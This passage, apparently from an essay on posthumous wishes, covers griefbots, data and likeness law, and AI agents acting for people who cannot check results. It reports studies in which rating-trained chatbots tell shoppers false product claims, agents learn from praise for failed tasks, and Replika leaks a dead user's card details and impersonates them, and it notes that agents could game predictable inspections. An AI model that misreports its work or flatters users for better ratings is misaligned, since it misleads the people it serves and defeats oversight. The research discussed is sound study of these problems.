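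When participants imagined themselves in Catherine's place, 59% opposed their own recreation and 28% would have agreed to it. The same people gave all the ratings, so some may have guessed that the news about Catherine was supposed to change their minds. An android ordered by friends is also an unusual case, and people might object less to a chatbot made for a widow.

A larger survey in Japan asked 2,749 people about eight ways internet companies might use their posts and photographs after they died. Fewer than 10% would let the public read their posts. Only 4% to 5% would accept an AI system that answered other people's questions from those posts, and about 2% would accept uses such as parodies of their photographs. More people accepted public reading and the AI system if the company paid them while they were alive than if it paid their heirs or nobody. If paid while alive, 11% of 18- to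 29-year-olds would allow the AI system. When someone else's wishes were unclear, 86% of respondents said they would not make money from that person's data.

However, people who wanted companies to delete their accounts were about as likely to allow these uses as people who wanted their accounts left alone. Those answers are hard to reconcile, which suggests that many respondents had no settled wish and answered each question separately. If only wishes people have formed can affect how well their lives go, surveys like this overstate how many people have a posthumous interest in their data. They are better evidence of what people would mind if they thought about it.

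*Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave* (Arbel and Lopez, 2025) draws on a nationwide US survey that found broad support for memorials controlled by the family and for educational uses, but overwhelming opposition to commercial or political uses, even by relatives. These responses look more permissive than the reaction to Catherine's friends, perhaps because friends are not family, or because a memorial sounds gentler than an android.

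### Choosing a default

The simplest choice is between requiring a person's consent and allowing use unless the person refused. Suppose survivors want to make a griefbot of each of 100 people whose wishes match those in the American experiment, and only one in ten people records a wish. Requiring consent would prevent about 25 griefbots that the dead person wanted, while allowing them unless the person refused would permit about 53 that the dead person didn't want. On a desire theory, requiring consent is therefore better for the dead, unless those who want a griefbot want it more than twice as strongly as the others object. Requiring consent also takes less effort overall, since fewer people have to record a wish.

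This calculation leaves out the survivors. The researcher who ran the experiment argues that people who respect the dead person's wishes would gain little from an unwanted griefbot. That may be true of some mourners, but Ted wanted forgiveness so badly that he might have gained a great deal.

| If the person left no instructions | Whom the rule mainly protects | Account that best supports it |
|---|---|---|
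| Nobody may imitate them | The dead who would have objected | Rights that outlive their holder, or frustrated desire if most people object |
| Survivors may imitate them | Mourners, and the dead who wanted it but never said so | Effects on the living |
| The family decides | Relatives, and the dead if their relatives know them well | Effects on the living, or dishonour that the person would have minded |
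| The family may do so for remembrance, but nobody may for profit or politics | Mourners, and the dead who had typical wishes | Rules that everyone has reason to want |

A consent requirement, like the presumption about a dead man's sperm, makes more sense for people who never thought about the question if it rests on a right to control the use of what is theirs. In *Post-Mortem Data Protection in the Digital Age*, Conti offers another basis: digital remains are bound up with a person's identity and so deserve protection as part of human dignity. That would cover people who had no wishes about their data. But Diogenes is a problem here too, because it is hard to see how using someone's old messages violates their dignity if they wouldn't have cared.

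Spitale and Germani discuss a principle of mutual consent, under which both the dead person and the person who talks to the griefbot must have agreed to it. Requiring the second person's consent protects the living. A father might pay for a griefbot of himself to send his daughter a message every birthday, but his consent doesn't give him authority over whether she receives the messages.

Letting the family decide works well if relatives know what the person wanted and care about it. But relatives also have wishes of their own, as Christopher Pelkey's sister did, and may disagree with each other. This rule does at least give somebody the power to object to what strangers do, as Qiao Renliang's father did when he asked for an AI video of his son to be removed.

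Arbel and Lopez want the default to depend on the use. Probate courts, which handle wills and estates, would presume that relatives may use digital remains for memorials and education, and that nobody may use them for anything else without explicit consent. Evidence of what a particular person wanted could overturn the presumption. Courts could adopt this approach without new legislation, and the defaults could change as people's preferences change.

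This seems the best of the four for people who left no instructions, because it follows what most people appear to want unless there is evidence that the individual wanted something else. Its weakness is that the categories overlap. A company that charges Ted a monthly fee to talk to Alice is selling a memorial, so a court would have to decide whether the use is private remembrance or commerce.

Haneman (2025), in *The Law of Digital Resurrection*, proposes giving the dead a right to have their data deleted, rather than control over whether others recreate them. An advantage is that deletion leaves less material for an imitation. But it would not have stopped Ted, who needs only the messages Alice sent to his phone, unless the right extended to letters and photographs that other people keep.

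### When consent is not enough

Even clear consent may not settle what happens to a person's likeness after death. Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, worked with the company Eternos to make an interactive version of himself. He recorded 300 phrases so that software could copy his voice, and answered questions about his life. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, point out that the interactive version also depends on large language models from outside the company, so what it says could change if those models change. Bommer's wife was unsure whether she would use it after he died.

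His consent resembles the conditional wishes discussed earlier. He may have wanted his family to have the version he had tested, but not one that a later model made more talkative or more pious. If so, a large enough change cancels his wish, and running the system no longer gives him what he wanted. Since he can't review the new version, somebody else has to. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that people affected by an imitation should be able to ask for notice, review, correction or partial removal, without each having a veto.

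### Data protection after death

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see, correct and delete data that organisations hold about them. It doesn't apply to the dead, though member states may make their own rules. A hedonist could accept this exclusion, but it leaves living people without assurance that anyone will respect their wishes about their data after they die. In 2022, EU members signed a non-binding declaration that everyone should be able to decide what happens to their accounts and information after death.

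According to CNIL's *Our Data After Us* (2025), a report by the French data protection authority, eleven member states have added rules about the dead. Their defaults differ:

- Denmark applies the GDPR for ten years after a person's death.
- Estonia extends people's consent for ten years after death, or twenty if they died as minors, unless they decided otherwise.
- Slovenia gives close relatives a dead person's data on request, unless that person expressly prohibited it. Spain has similar rules.
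- France has allowed people since 2016 to leave instructions about storing, deleting and sharing their data. Without instructions, heirs can close accounts, object to further use of the data, and receive files that resemble family memories.

The French system comes closest to letting the dead person decide, but few people know about it. The law provides for a national register of instructions, but the register did not exist in 2025 because the government had never issued the necessary decrees. People could still leave instructions with a particular company or with a notary.

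Germany has no special rules about the data of the dead, so its courts have relied on inheritance law. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice heard the case of a fifteen-year-old girl who had been killed by a train. Her parents wanted to read her Facebook account to find out whether she had been suicidal. The court held that social media accounts pass to heirs like other property. The parents had a strong reason to read the account, but heirs don't need one under this rule. The girl's own wishes about her privacy would have mattered only if she had recorded them.

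In an early American case, Yahoo refused to give the family of Justin Ellsworth, a soldier who died in Iraq, access to his email, and a judge ordered the company to hand over copies. Later state laws gave more protection to privacy. Under these laws, according to CNIL, the person handling an estate can generally see a list of the dead person's communications, but can read them only if that person had consented or a court orders it.

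### Faces and voices

Likeness laws deal with imitations more directly, but most protect something that can be sold. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers a person's voice as well as their name and image, and the rights pass to heirs. A California law in force since 2025 requires consent from whoever holds a dead celebrity's rights before a digital replica can appear in certain films and recordings. Arbel and Lopez object that such measures mostly help the famous. Robin Williams could afford an estate plan that restricted the use of his likeness, but most people lack his fame and access to lawyers.

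On 11 December 2025, New York changed its law to require companies to get consent from heirs or executors before using a dead person's name, voice or image commercially, if that name, voice or image had commercial value when the person died or because of the death (Debevoise, *New York Enacts Landmark AI & Right of Publicity Laws*, 2025). A separate rule covers digital replicas of dead performers. According to the law firm MSK, it applies to those who lived in New York when they died and regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument.

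The changes took effect when the governor signed them, but they may face a federal challenge. That day, President Trump signed an order directing the Department of Justice to contest state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026) suggests that the administration may treat likeness rights as outside the order.

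Under rules like New York's, heirs give consent for a digital replica, as Val Kilmer's estate did for his film. An actor who hated the idea of being replicated but never put this in writing could appear as a replica because his children sold permission. On a desire theory, the sale would harm him. These laws make more sense as protection for an inheritance than for the wishes of the person who left it.

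Denmark's plan would protect people whether or not they are famous. A 2025 draft would prohibit publicly sharing realistic digital imitations of people without their consent (translation published by the performers' rights organisation AEPO-ARTIS, 2025). The protection would last until fifty years after the year of their death, with exceptions for satire and parody. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), people could then use existing EU procedures to report an imitation to online platforms as illegal content.

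The Danish government planned to bring the law into force in July 2026 but was still seeking parliament's approval that October, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, told the Danish newspaper B.T. that she hoped it would take effect at the turn of the year. Cyprus created a similar right in March 2026, but such a right helps the dead only if the law makes it continue after death.

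China's rules on synthetic media mainly govern the companies that provide it and the labels they must use. Its Civil Code separately lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue over misuse of that person's likeness, reputation or remains. This helps relatives like Qiao's parents against strangers, but helps them little when the widower makes the imitation.

None of these likeness laws clearly applies to Ted's private griefbot. He isn't selling anything, Alice wasn't a performer, and nobody else can see it. Nor do they clearly apply to the plan of Catherine's friends, which most participants in the American experiment found unacceptable. The law is strictest about public and commercial imitations, which may be reasonable, since enforcing a ban on private ones would mean searching mourners' phones. But the companies that supply griefbots are easier to regulate.

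### What companies let people decide

Large technology companies offer some choices about accounts. In *Dead Men Tell No Tales*, van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou (2025) compare their policies:

| Company | What happens after a user dies |
|---|---|
| Apple | A contact the user chose can see selected data with an access key and a death certificate, but not saved passwords |
| Meta | A chosen contact can manage or delete a memorial account, but can't read the user's messages |
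| Google | Close relatives or representatives can ask for deletion or for access to data |
| Microsoft | Access requires a court order or subpoena |
| X | The company closes the account when family or the estate provides documents, but gives no access to its contents |

Google also lets users decide in advance what will happen if their account becomes inactive. Few people use such tools. In a 2017 survey of 478 Israeli internet users, 18% knew about Google's or Facebook's version and 6% had activated one. The settings control access to an account, so users can choose who will receive their photographs but not whether that person may turn them into an avatar.

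Van Kempen and colleagues found that AI chatbots make even less provision for a user's death. Users can delete their own conversations, but the policies hardly consider what happens when a user dies. To test how the chatbots would respond to a death, the researchers opened six accounts with ChatGPT and Replika, a companion app, and gave them invented personal details, including a credit card number. A day later they told each chatbot that the account's owner was a friend who had died, asked for the friend's details, and asked it to pretend to be the friend.

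ChatGPT refused to disclose the personal and financial information or to impersonate the friend. Replika disclosed the information and agreed to the impersonation. However, ChatGPT indicated that someone with access to the account could have its history deleted without proving that the owner was dead. The results are weak evidence of how either product behaves now, because they come from so few accounts and companies replace the models every few months. But they show why companies need to build a person's wishes into their systems, since a chatbot can't tell whether a request comes from a grieving friend or a thief.

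Services that make griefbots and memorials tend to ask little about the dead person's wishes. Shi and DiFranzo examined the public pages of 93 systems, including memorials for pets and tools for copying living people. Fourteen emphasised recordings that people made of themselves while alive, whereas 53 relied on uploaders' word that they were entitled to use the material. Only 11 described a clear way to report an impersonation or have it removed, and 18 had no visible way to object.

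One person did most of the classifying, and the companies may have safeguards that they don't publish. But a relative who objects to a griefbot usually has no account with the company, so they can see only its public pages. Someone made a Character.AI chatbot of Jennifer Crecente, a murdered young woman, without anyone's consent, and the company acknowledged only after a public outcry that this broke its rules.

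## Can an AI serve wishes whose fulfilment people never see?

Alice had to rely on Ted because she would never see where her ashes went. Living people are in a similar position when they pay for something they will never see. Some now give such jobs to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks for them. An agent can do a job badly while the person it works for remains happy, and common ways of training AI systems can make this more likely.

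### Two plans for a wetland

Suppose Nora gives money to save a wetland that a developer wants to drain. She lives on another continent and will never visit it, so economists would call the value she places on it existence value. An AI agent manages her gift and will send her one report when the project ends. It can choose between two plans:

- Plan A spends everything on buying the wetland's water rights. It has a 0.9 chance of saving the wetland, and the report will be a dull but accurate account of the legal work. Reading it will give Nora 4 units of pleasure.
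- Plan B spends half the money on a film crew. It has a 0.5 chance of saving the wetland, and the report will be a delightful film about herons, shot before anyone knows whether the wetland will survive. Watching it will give her 10 units of pleasure.

Suppose also that saving the wetland is worth 100 to Nora. If only fulfilment counts, Plan A is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 and Plan B is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. If only experience counts, Plan A is worth 4 and Plan B is worth 10.

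To apply theories that require awareness, we also have to know how likely Nora is to find out that the wetland is safe, which depends on the reports. Suppose she finishes the dull report only half the time, and the film always leaves her believing that the herons are safe. We also have to decide whether a true belief is enough for awareness. If the wetland does survive under Plan B, she has a true belief about it, but the film would have looked the same if it hadn't survived, so she arguably doesn't know.

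| What counts | Plan A | Plan B | Better for Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wetland is saved | 90 | 50 | A, by 40 |
| The pleasure of the report | 4 | 10 | B, by 6 |
| Both, added together | 94 | 60 | A, by 34 |
| She believes it is saved | 45 | 100 | B, by 55 |
| It is saved and she believes it | 45 | 50 | B, by 5 |
| It is saved and she knows it | 45 | 0 | A, by 45 |

The fifth row is sensitive to how readable the dull report is. If Nora finished it more than about 56% of the time, Plan A would come out ahead there too, so an agent that accepted this theory would have a good reason to write more clearly. The third row is much less sensitive. Plan A stays ahead as long as saving the wetland is worth more than 15 to Nora, because its extra 0.4 chance of success then outweighs 6 units of pleasure.

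If only desires about one's own life count, the pleasure of the report is probably the main thing at stake for Nora. But even someone who accepts that view, or hedonism, should hesitate to recommend Plan B. Nora gave the money to save a wetland. An agent that spent half of it to entertain her, because it judged this better for her, would be replacing her aim with its own view of her good. So we can agree that the agent should choose Plan A without agreeing on whether saving the wetland benefits her.

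### What a system learns from ratings

Whether an agent would choose Plan A depends on its training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict these choices, then adjust the first model so that its answers score highly, and no step requires anyone to visit the wetland.

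*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) gives a formal statement of the problem, building on work by Lang and colleagues in 2024. Let J(π) be the average score that an agent following the strategy π would get from an ideal evaluator, who sees everything the agent did and everything that resulted. Let J_obs(π) be its average score from an evaluator who sees only part of this. The evaluation error is the difference:

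Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

Suppose an ideal evaluator would give Plan A 90 and Plan B 50, but Nora, after seeing the reports, would give them 60 and 95. Her error is −30 for Plan A and +45 for Plan B. If the two errors were equal, she would still rank the plans correctly. Because they differ, she rates Plan B 35 points higher, although Plan A is 40 points better. An agent trained on her ratings would move towards Plan B even if it had no intention of deceiving her.

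Real ratings show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down. Transcripts with signs that the chatbot had led the user to adopt a false belief received an above-average share of positive ratings. The share was well below average when users had let the chatbot make moral judgements or act for them in ways that went against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. So ratings were low only where people noticed that something had gone wrong. The data can't show how the same users would have rated different replies, but they fit what we would expect from Nora.

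Predicting people's ratings more accurately wouldn't help, because a preference model that predicted Nora's ratings perfectly would still favour Plan B. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree, to the preferences people express rather than to mistakes in modelling them. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that fine-tuning models on users' preferences made the models more sycophantic, and that people then favoured the sycophancy in their preference judgements.

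### Training on how things turned out

An obvious remedy is to ask people for their ratings later, when they know what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products whose features only the chatbot could see. To avoid making real people live with thousands of bad purchases, the study had a larger language model play the shopper, decide what to buy and compare the service it received from different chatbot replies. In one version of the training, this model judged the service straight after the conversation, while in the other it was first told whether the purchase met the requirement. The training used 10,000 comparisons for each type of advice.

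Liang and colleagues measured how well the shopper really did on a scale from −1 to 1. Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. As the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. In one example, none of the products had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained on later ratings told the shopper that none did.

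The researchers then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the shopper really did (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, based on decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

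The first row alone makes the two chatbots look equally good. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which tested AI assistants in 2,400 scenarios, also found that RLHF made models markedly more indifferent to whether their statements were true.

The *RLHS* training used simulated outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulation can work even if it is partly inaccurate, provided it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper. Raising a shopper's hopes doesn't change whether the simulated television has 8K resolution, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

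This matters for Nora because she needn't be the evaluator in such a scheme. A simulated donor could learn what happened to a simulated wetland and rate the agent accordingly, even though the real donor would never find out. But a television's resolution is much easier to simulate than a wetland's survival over decades, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be too simple for long, complicated processes. Making the simulated outcome independent of the chatbot's claims removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it doesn't correct errors in the simulation. If the simulation overestimates how often film crews save wetlands, an agent trained on it will still learn to hire them.

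### Customers who cannot see the result

The shoppers in *RLHS* learned whether their purchase was suitable. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when the people giving feedback never find out. Small language models worked on tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In some runs, the judge accepted attempts based on the true outcome. In others, the judge was a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction, and accepted an attempt if the user had clearly approved of the result.

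In a simulated online shop where users knew whether they had got the right product, learning from their reactions worked for a while. After two weeks, four of the five runs scored between 53 and 60 out of 100, close to the 63 that models reached by learning from true outcomes.

Kongsilp then moved the same judge to a simulated customer service desk, where the agent changed bookings and orders in a database that customers couldn't see. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent failed to do so, but the customer thanked it and said, "That is all I needed." The judge gave this the top score with 99% confidence, and the failure became a lesson. Across the runs, 80% of the lessons were failures of this kind, in which the judge read the customer correctly but the customer was mistaken about what the agent had done.

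After 30 days of learning from reactions, the larger of the two models completed 4% of its test tasks, down from 23%. Learning from true outcomes also made it worse overall, lowering its score to 13%, perhaps because most of its successes were in airline tasks and it became narrower. With only three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% isn't statistically significant, and the smaller model ended slightly better after learning from reactions than from true outcomes. The larger model showed a clearer difference in the airline tasks, where it ended at 2% after learning from reactions and 35% after learning from outcomes.

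These results are therefore weak evidence that training on outcomes makes agents good at their jobs. They are stronger evidence about what agents learn from gratitude, because the reason the lessons were bad doesn't depend on model size. However well a system reads people's reactions, it can't learn from them what those people never knew. Kongsilp's customers were simulated, but the agent would learn just as little about the wetland from Nora's thanks for the film.

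Even a well-informed judge may not be enough if the feedback consists of comparisons. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) started with a model that accurately predicted the results of actions such as a robot pushing an object. Further training on a truthful judge's comparisons moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occur, while training on the outcomes themselves moved at most 1.4 points. Nora's agent needs accurate predictions, because it can't choose well between the plans if it gets the 0.9 and the 0.5 wrong. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training for this by rewarding a model's predictions according to how events later turned out. An agent could practise on past conservation projects whose results are known.

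### When the long-term measure is also a rating

Companies can often track whether people come back, a long-term measure that is much cheaper than checking results. A charity could reward Nora's agent if she gives again next year. But she might give again because she loved the film.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) reports work on Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the researchers' company. In simulated conversations, choosing the replies that seemed likeliest to bring users back raised the predicted return rate by only 0.78 percentage points, while choosing replies likely to make users agree raised it by 1.03 points. Users of the second version also mentioned less distress, but they wrote shorter messages, and the researchers concluded that they were disclosing less rather than feeling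 better.

Zhu and colleagues avoided this by combining 26 signals, including signs that users were gaining insight, and the resulting chatbot brought more people back in a live test. They defend measuring return visits by arguing that people have to return to benefit from the support, and they report that people who use Ash more tend to improve more. That may be reasonable for a chatbot whose users can tell to some extent whether they feel better, but whether a donor returns is a much worse guide to the condition of a wetland the donor never sees.

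Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and similar platforms, have already had this problem. Their designers found that clicks were a poor guide to what served users and replaced them with measures such as long-term retention, which often failed to reduce harms like addiction and sometimes made them worse. Denton and colleagues want developers to train for people's long-term well-being instead, but say that nobody yet has a scalable way to measure it or trace it to particular things a model did. They also warn of paternalism, since what people want may conflict with what others think is good for them. In Nora's case, Plan B is the paternalistic choice, so an agent can avoid paternalism by doing what she asked.

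### Three accounts of what an AI should aim at

Before these experiments, writers on AI had disagreed about what an AI that works for people should try to do. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, and that it should begin uncertain about what these are and learn about them mainly from what people do. Russell's preferences cover anything a person might care about, including things far away and far in the future, so his proposed objective favours Plan A.

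The difficulty lies in learning preferences from behaviour. Many AI researchers assume that people choose roughly in line with the following rule, where c is a choice, E[U(c)] is how much value the person expects from it, and β is how reliably they pick the best option:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

The expected value depends on what the person believes. Suppose Nora thinks that each plan has a 0.7 chance of success. The plans then differ only in the report, so she will probably choose the film. An AI that assumed she knew the true chances would infer that saving the wetland is worth less than 15 to her, when it is worth 100. To infer people's wishes from their choices, a system also has to work out what they mistakenly believe. Russell knew that preferences are hard to infer from behaviour, but the problem is especially bad for results people never see, because experience never corrects their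 mistakes.

John Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that people care about things they can't observe, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet, and about how those things really are. He imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person gives a low rank to any world whose pictures include mass graves, but fails to notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI may then learn that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

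Wentworth's main point is that people's wishes are about things as they picture them, and an AI may picture the world quite differently. Nora thinks of a place with reeds and herons, while the agent may have a model of water levels, nitrates and property boundaries. If the developer drains the wetland and builds another one ten miles away with the same birds, we have to decide what she wants before we can say whether her wish is satisfied. In the worst cases, what the person cares about doesn't exist, as in Wentworth's example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Nora might want the wetland saved for a species of crane that, unknown to her, disappeared from it years ago. On McDaniel and Bradley's rule, that fact cancels her wish if it was conditional on the cranes being there. The agent could ask her whether it was.

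The name "pointers problem" covers several related difficulties, as the follow-up post *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) explains, and solving one needn't solve the others. An AI might know exactly which wetland Nora means and what would count as saving it, and still learn from her ratings to make films instead of saving it. The experiments since 2025 mostly concern this difficulty with learning from ratings. Their tasks had results that a computer could check, such as whether a television had 8K resolution or a flight had been cancelled, so nobody had to work out what the user's words referred to.

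In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the aim that Russell and Wentworth share. They argue that people construct their preferences from deeper reasons and values, and that these preferences change, conflict, and depend on the situation. They conclude that an AI should meet standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on. A general assistant, for instance, should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

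A trustee is the natural model for an agent that manages a gift. A good trustee spends the money on its stated purpose, reports failures honestly, and doesn't choose projects because they will make an attractive report. These standards support Plan A whatever we think about well-being, and even if Nora's choice between the plans rested on a mistake. That seems to be an advantage over trying to match her preferences. The model is less helpful when the purpose itself is unclear, as with the replacement wetland, because a trustee also has to find out what the donor meant.

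Standards also don't guarantee that an agent that appears to serve a wish actually does. If evaluators reward an agent for seeming like a good trustee, it may learn to write reports that make it seem like one. Developers already train models on data generated from written principles as well as on people's ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into undermining users' own judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies hardly changed how often the replies undermined that judgement. So this model didn't favour such replies, as users apparently did, but it did little to discourage them.

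### Having someone else check

If Nora can't check the result, somebody else could. A charity whose agents manage thousands of gifts might send inspectors to a random sample of the sites and train the agents on what they find. How it combines their findings with donors' ratings makes a large difference. Suppose an inspected project scores 100 if the wetland survived and 0 if it didn't, while every other project gets the donor's rating, which is 60 for Plan A and 95 for Plan B. If inspectors visit a share p of the projects, the average scores are:

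Plan A: 90p + 60(1 − p)

Plan B: 50p + 95(1 − p)

Plan A does better only if p is above about 47%. If the charity ignores the ratings and trains only on inspected projects, Plan A does better even with few inspections, as long as there are enough to show the difference between the plans.

If the agent ignores the ratings, it learns from fewer examples. In Kongsilp's online shop, the four successful runs that learned only from clear approval got mostly correct lessons, but only about two a day. Their scores fell from between 53 and 60 after two weeks to between 9 and 22 after sixty days. Kongsilp doesn't know why, and in an earlier experiment, runs with even fewer lessons had kept their gains for two weeks. Still, the result is a reason not to assume a few reliable checks will be enough.

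*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends collecting opinions later, which helps when the consequences eventually reach the person. It would help a shopper but not Nora, unless someone told her what the inspectors had found. Telling her would also make her ratings better training data, because they would then depend partly on the state of the wetland.

Inspectors also see only part of what happens. If they visit every June, an agent could learn to keep the wetland flooded in June. Unannounced visits would make this harder. The inspectors would also need to look for what Nora cared about. If nobody had asked her whether that was the herons, the water or that particular piece of land, they could approve a project she would have considered a failure.

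## What should an AI agent do with instructions after its user dies?

Inspectors could check the wetland whether or not Nora was alive, but some AI agents depend on their users to notice when something goes wrong. Suppose Nora also has a personal agent with access to her email, files and bank account. She has told it to renew her gym membership every January, send her daughter a letter on each birthday, delete her diaries at the end of the year, and give $50 a month to a wetland charity. In November she dies in a car accident.

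Nothing in this arrangement stops the agent when its user dies. It can keep paying the charity until somebody tells the bank about her death, and in January it will renew her gym membership for another year. *A Post-Mortem Protocol for AI Agents* (2026), a developer's proposal called WAKE, warns of automated messages going "to the living from the dead".

### The rule for human agents

If Nora had employed a human assistant, the law would be fairly clear. Under the general US rules in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the death of the principal, the person an agent acts for, ends the agent's authority, but only once the agent has notice of it. So an assistant who pays the charity the next morning, before hearing the news, still has authority. After that, as the law firm Keystone Law explains, control of the dead person's property passes to the estate,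 which an executor or administrator manages.

Courts used to be stricter about acts done for someone who had died. In *Weber v. Bridgman*, a New York case from 1889, Hartwig acted under a power of attorney after Weber, who had given it to him, was dead. The court held that the act was void, even though Bridgman, who dealt with Hartwig, had not heard about the death. Under the newer approach in the Arizona Legislature's *14-5504. Revocation; termination; effect; notice*, if someone acts in good faith under a durable power of attorney without actually knowing of the death, the act generally binds whoever inherits. Death also does not undo what an agent has already finished, as a Michigan court held in *In Re Capuzzi Estate*.

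These rules apply to Nora's software only by analogy. In an agency law textbook, Kleinberger (2011) states that a computer program cannot be a legal agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) suggests that agency law can still help determine who is liable when a program exceeds its authority, but warns against treating AI systems as if they were people.

The analogy with a human assistant is hardest to apply when deciding whether an AI agent has notice of its user's death. Suppose a friend emails condolences to Nora's family and copies in her old address. A human assistant who read the email would know she was dead, but her AI agent might process it and keep making payments. If notice required the program to have recorded the death, companies would have a reason to build agents that never check.

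### What lawyers and developers have proposed

Lawyers and developers have written little about AI agents whose users have died. Most advice about AI and estates covers other topics. ElderLawAnswers' *AI and the Digital Afterlife* (2026), for example, focuses on AI replicas of the dead and the risks of using public AI tools to think through private legal decisions.

Morgan Legal Group's *AI, Digital Assets & Your 2026 NY Estate Plan* discusses agents that trade shares and pay bills. It advises people to check what each service does when a customer dies, update their power of attorney, and leave a letter explaining how to manage or shut down the agent. But the power of attorney would help Nora's family only while she was alive, for instance if she were in a coma. After her death, they would have to rely on her will and the letter.

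Some developers' rules would stop an agent after its user dies, even though they don't mention death. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires every grant of autonomy to include a shutdown timer. When the time runs out, the assistant must stop until someone confirms a new grant, and only the original user or developer can approve changes. With a one-year timer, Nora's agent might renew her gym membership once more and then stop everything, including the letters. The timer would limit the damage, but it treats all her instructions alike.

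WAKE, by contrast, asks the user to decide in advance. If the user is inactive for longer than a set period, the agent tries every way of reaching them and then asks a designated person to confirm the death. The agent pauses tasks that require discretion, keeps critical ones going for a while, and carries out the user's plan for messages, access and deletion. WAKE is only a proposal, so for now it is mainly useful as a list of what a user would have to decide.

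### Four instructions

Nora wanted the gym membership so that she could exercise. That wish depended on her being alive, so it ended when she died. The American Law Institute's rules lead to the same result, because an agent's authority also ends when the agent should conclude that the principal would no longer agree. The agent only needs to check whether anyone else uses the membership.

Her wish about the diaries probably still holds after her death. If she wanted nobody to read them, it is now more pressing, because she can no longer guard them herself. But she chose to have them deleted at the end of the year, perhaps because she meant to reread them first and keep a few pages. Neither deleting the diaries nor reading them can be undone, so giving the files to her family while everyone decides is not a neutral choice.

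Nora's reason for the birthday letters is unclear. She may have wanted her daughter to hear from her every year, or she may have wanted help staying in touch while she was busy. It also matters who writes the letters. If she left twenty finished letters, the agent only has to deliver them. If the agent drafts each one and she used to approve it, nobody approves the drafts after her death, and the agent becomes a griefbot.

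People's wishes for what an agent should do after their death vary too much for it to guess. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) describes a public website where an AI interviewer helps people draft instructions for an agent to follow after they die. The site never activates the agents. One participant, from a family that venerates its ancestors, wanted the agent to greet the grandchildren each spring at Qingming, a festival for honouring the dead. Christian participants wanted their agents to speak about them but never as them. These are early observations from a few people, but they show that an instruction such as "send my daughter a letter" could mean quite different things to different people.

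Nora's wish about the charity probably survives if she wanted to protect wetlands. It doesn't if she was doing her share of a duty she thought people have while they earn a salary. Either way, the money in her account now belongs to her estate, so the agent has no right to spend it even if the wish survives. She could have left the charity a lump sum in her will. A fund that yields 4% would need $15,000 to pay $600 a year forever.

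| Instruction | After her death | What the agent should have asked |
|---|---|---|
| Renew my gym membership | Cancelled | Does anyone else use it? |
| Send my daughter a letter each birthday | Unclear | Should letters arrive after your death? Who writes them, for how long, and can she stop them? |
| Delete my diaries | Probably survives | If you die before the date, should I delete everything, and when? |
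| Give monthly to a charity | Probably survives, but the agent loses authority over the money | For how long, from what money, and is it in your will? |

The agent should also ask what evidence of her death to accept and who may tell it to stop. Asking once may not be enough, since few people have thought about these questions. Hu and Long's website lets people revise their instructions over several weeks. They can also try out the instructions by watching a simulated agent deal with a grieving relative, an impostor or an unexpected request.

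### Criteria for preferences that change

Research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people want, has a formal way to model users whose preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts with a user who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. In the paper's model, the user's preferences at step t are θ_t, and R_θ is the score of what happens under preferences θ. The same action can therefore score well under today's preferences and badly under tomorrow's.

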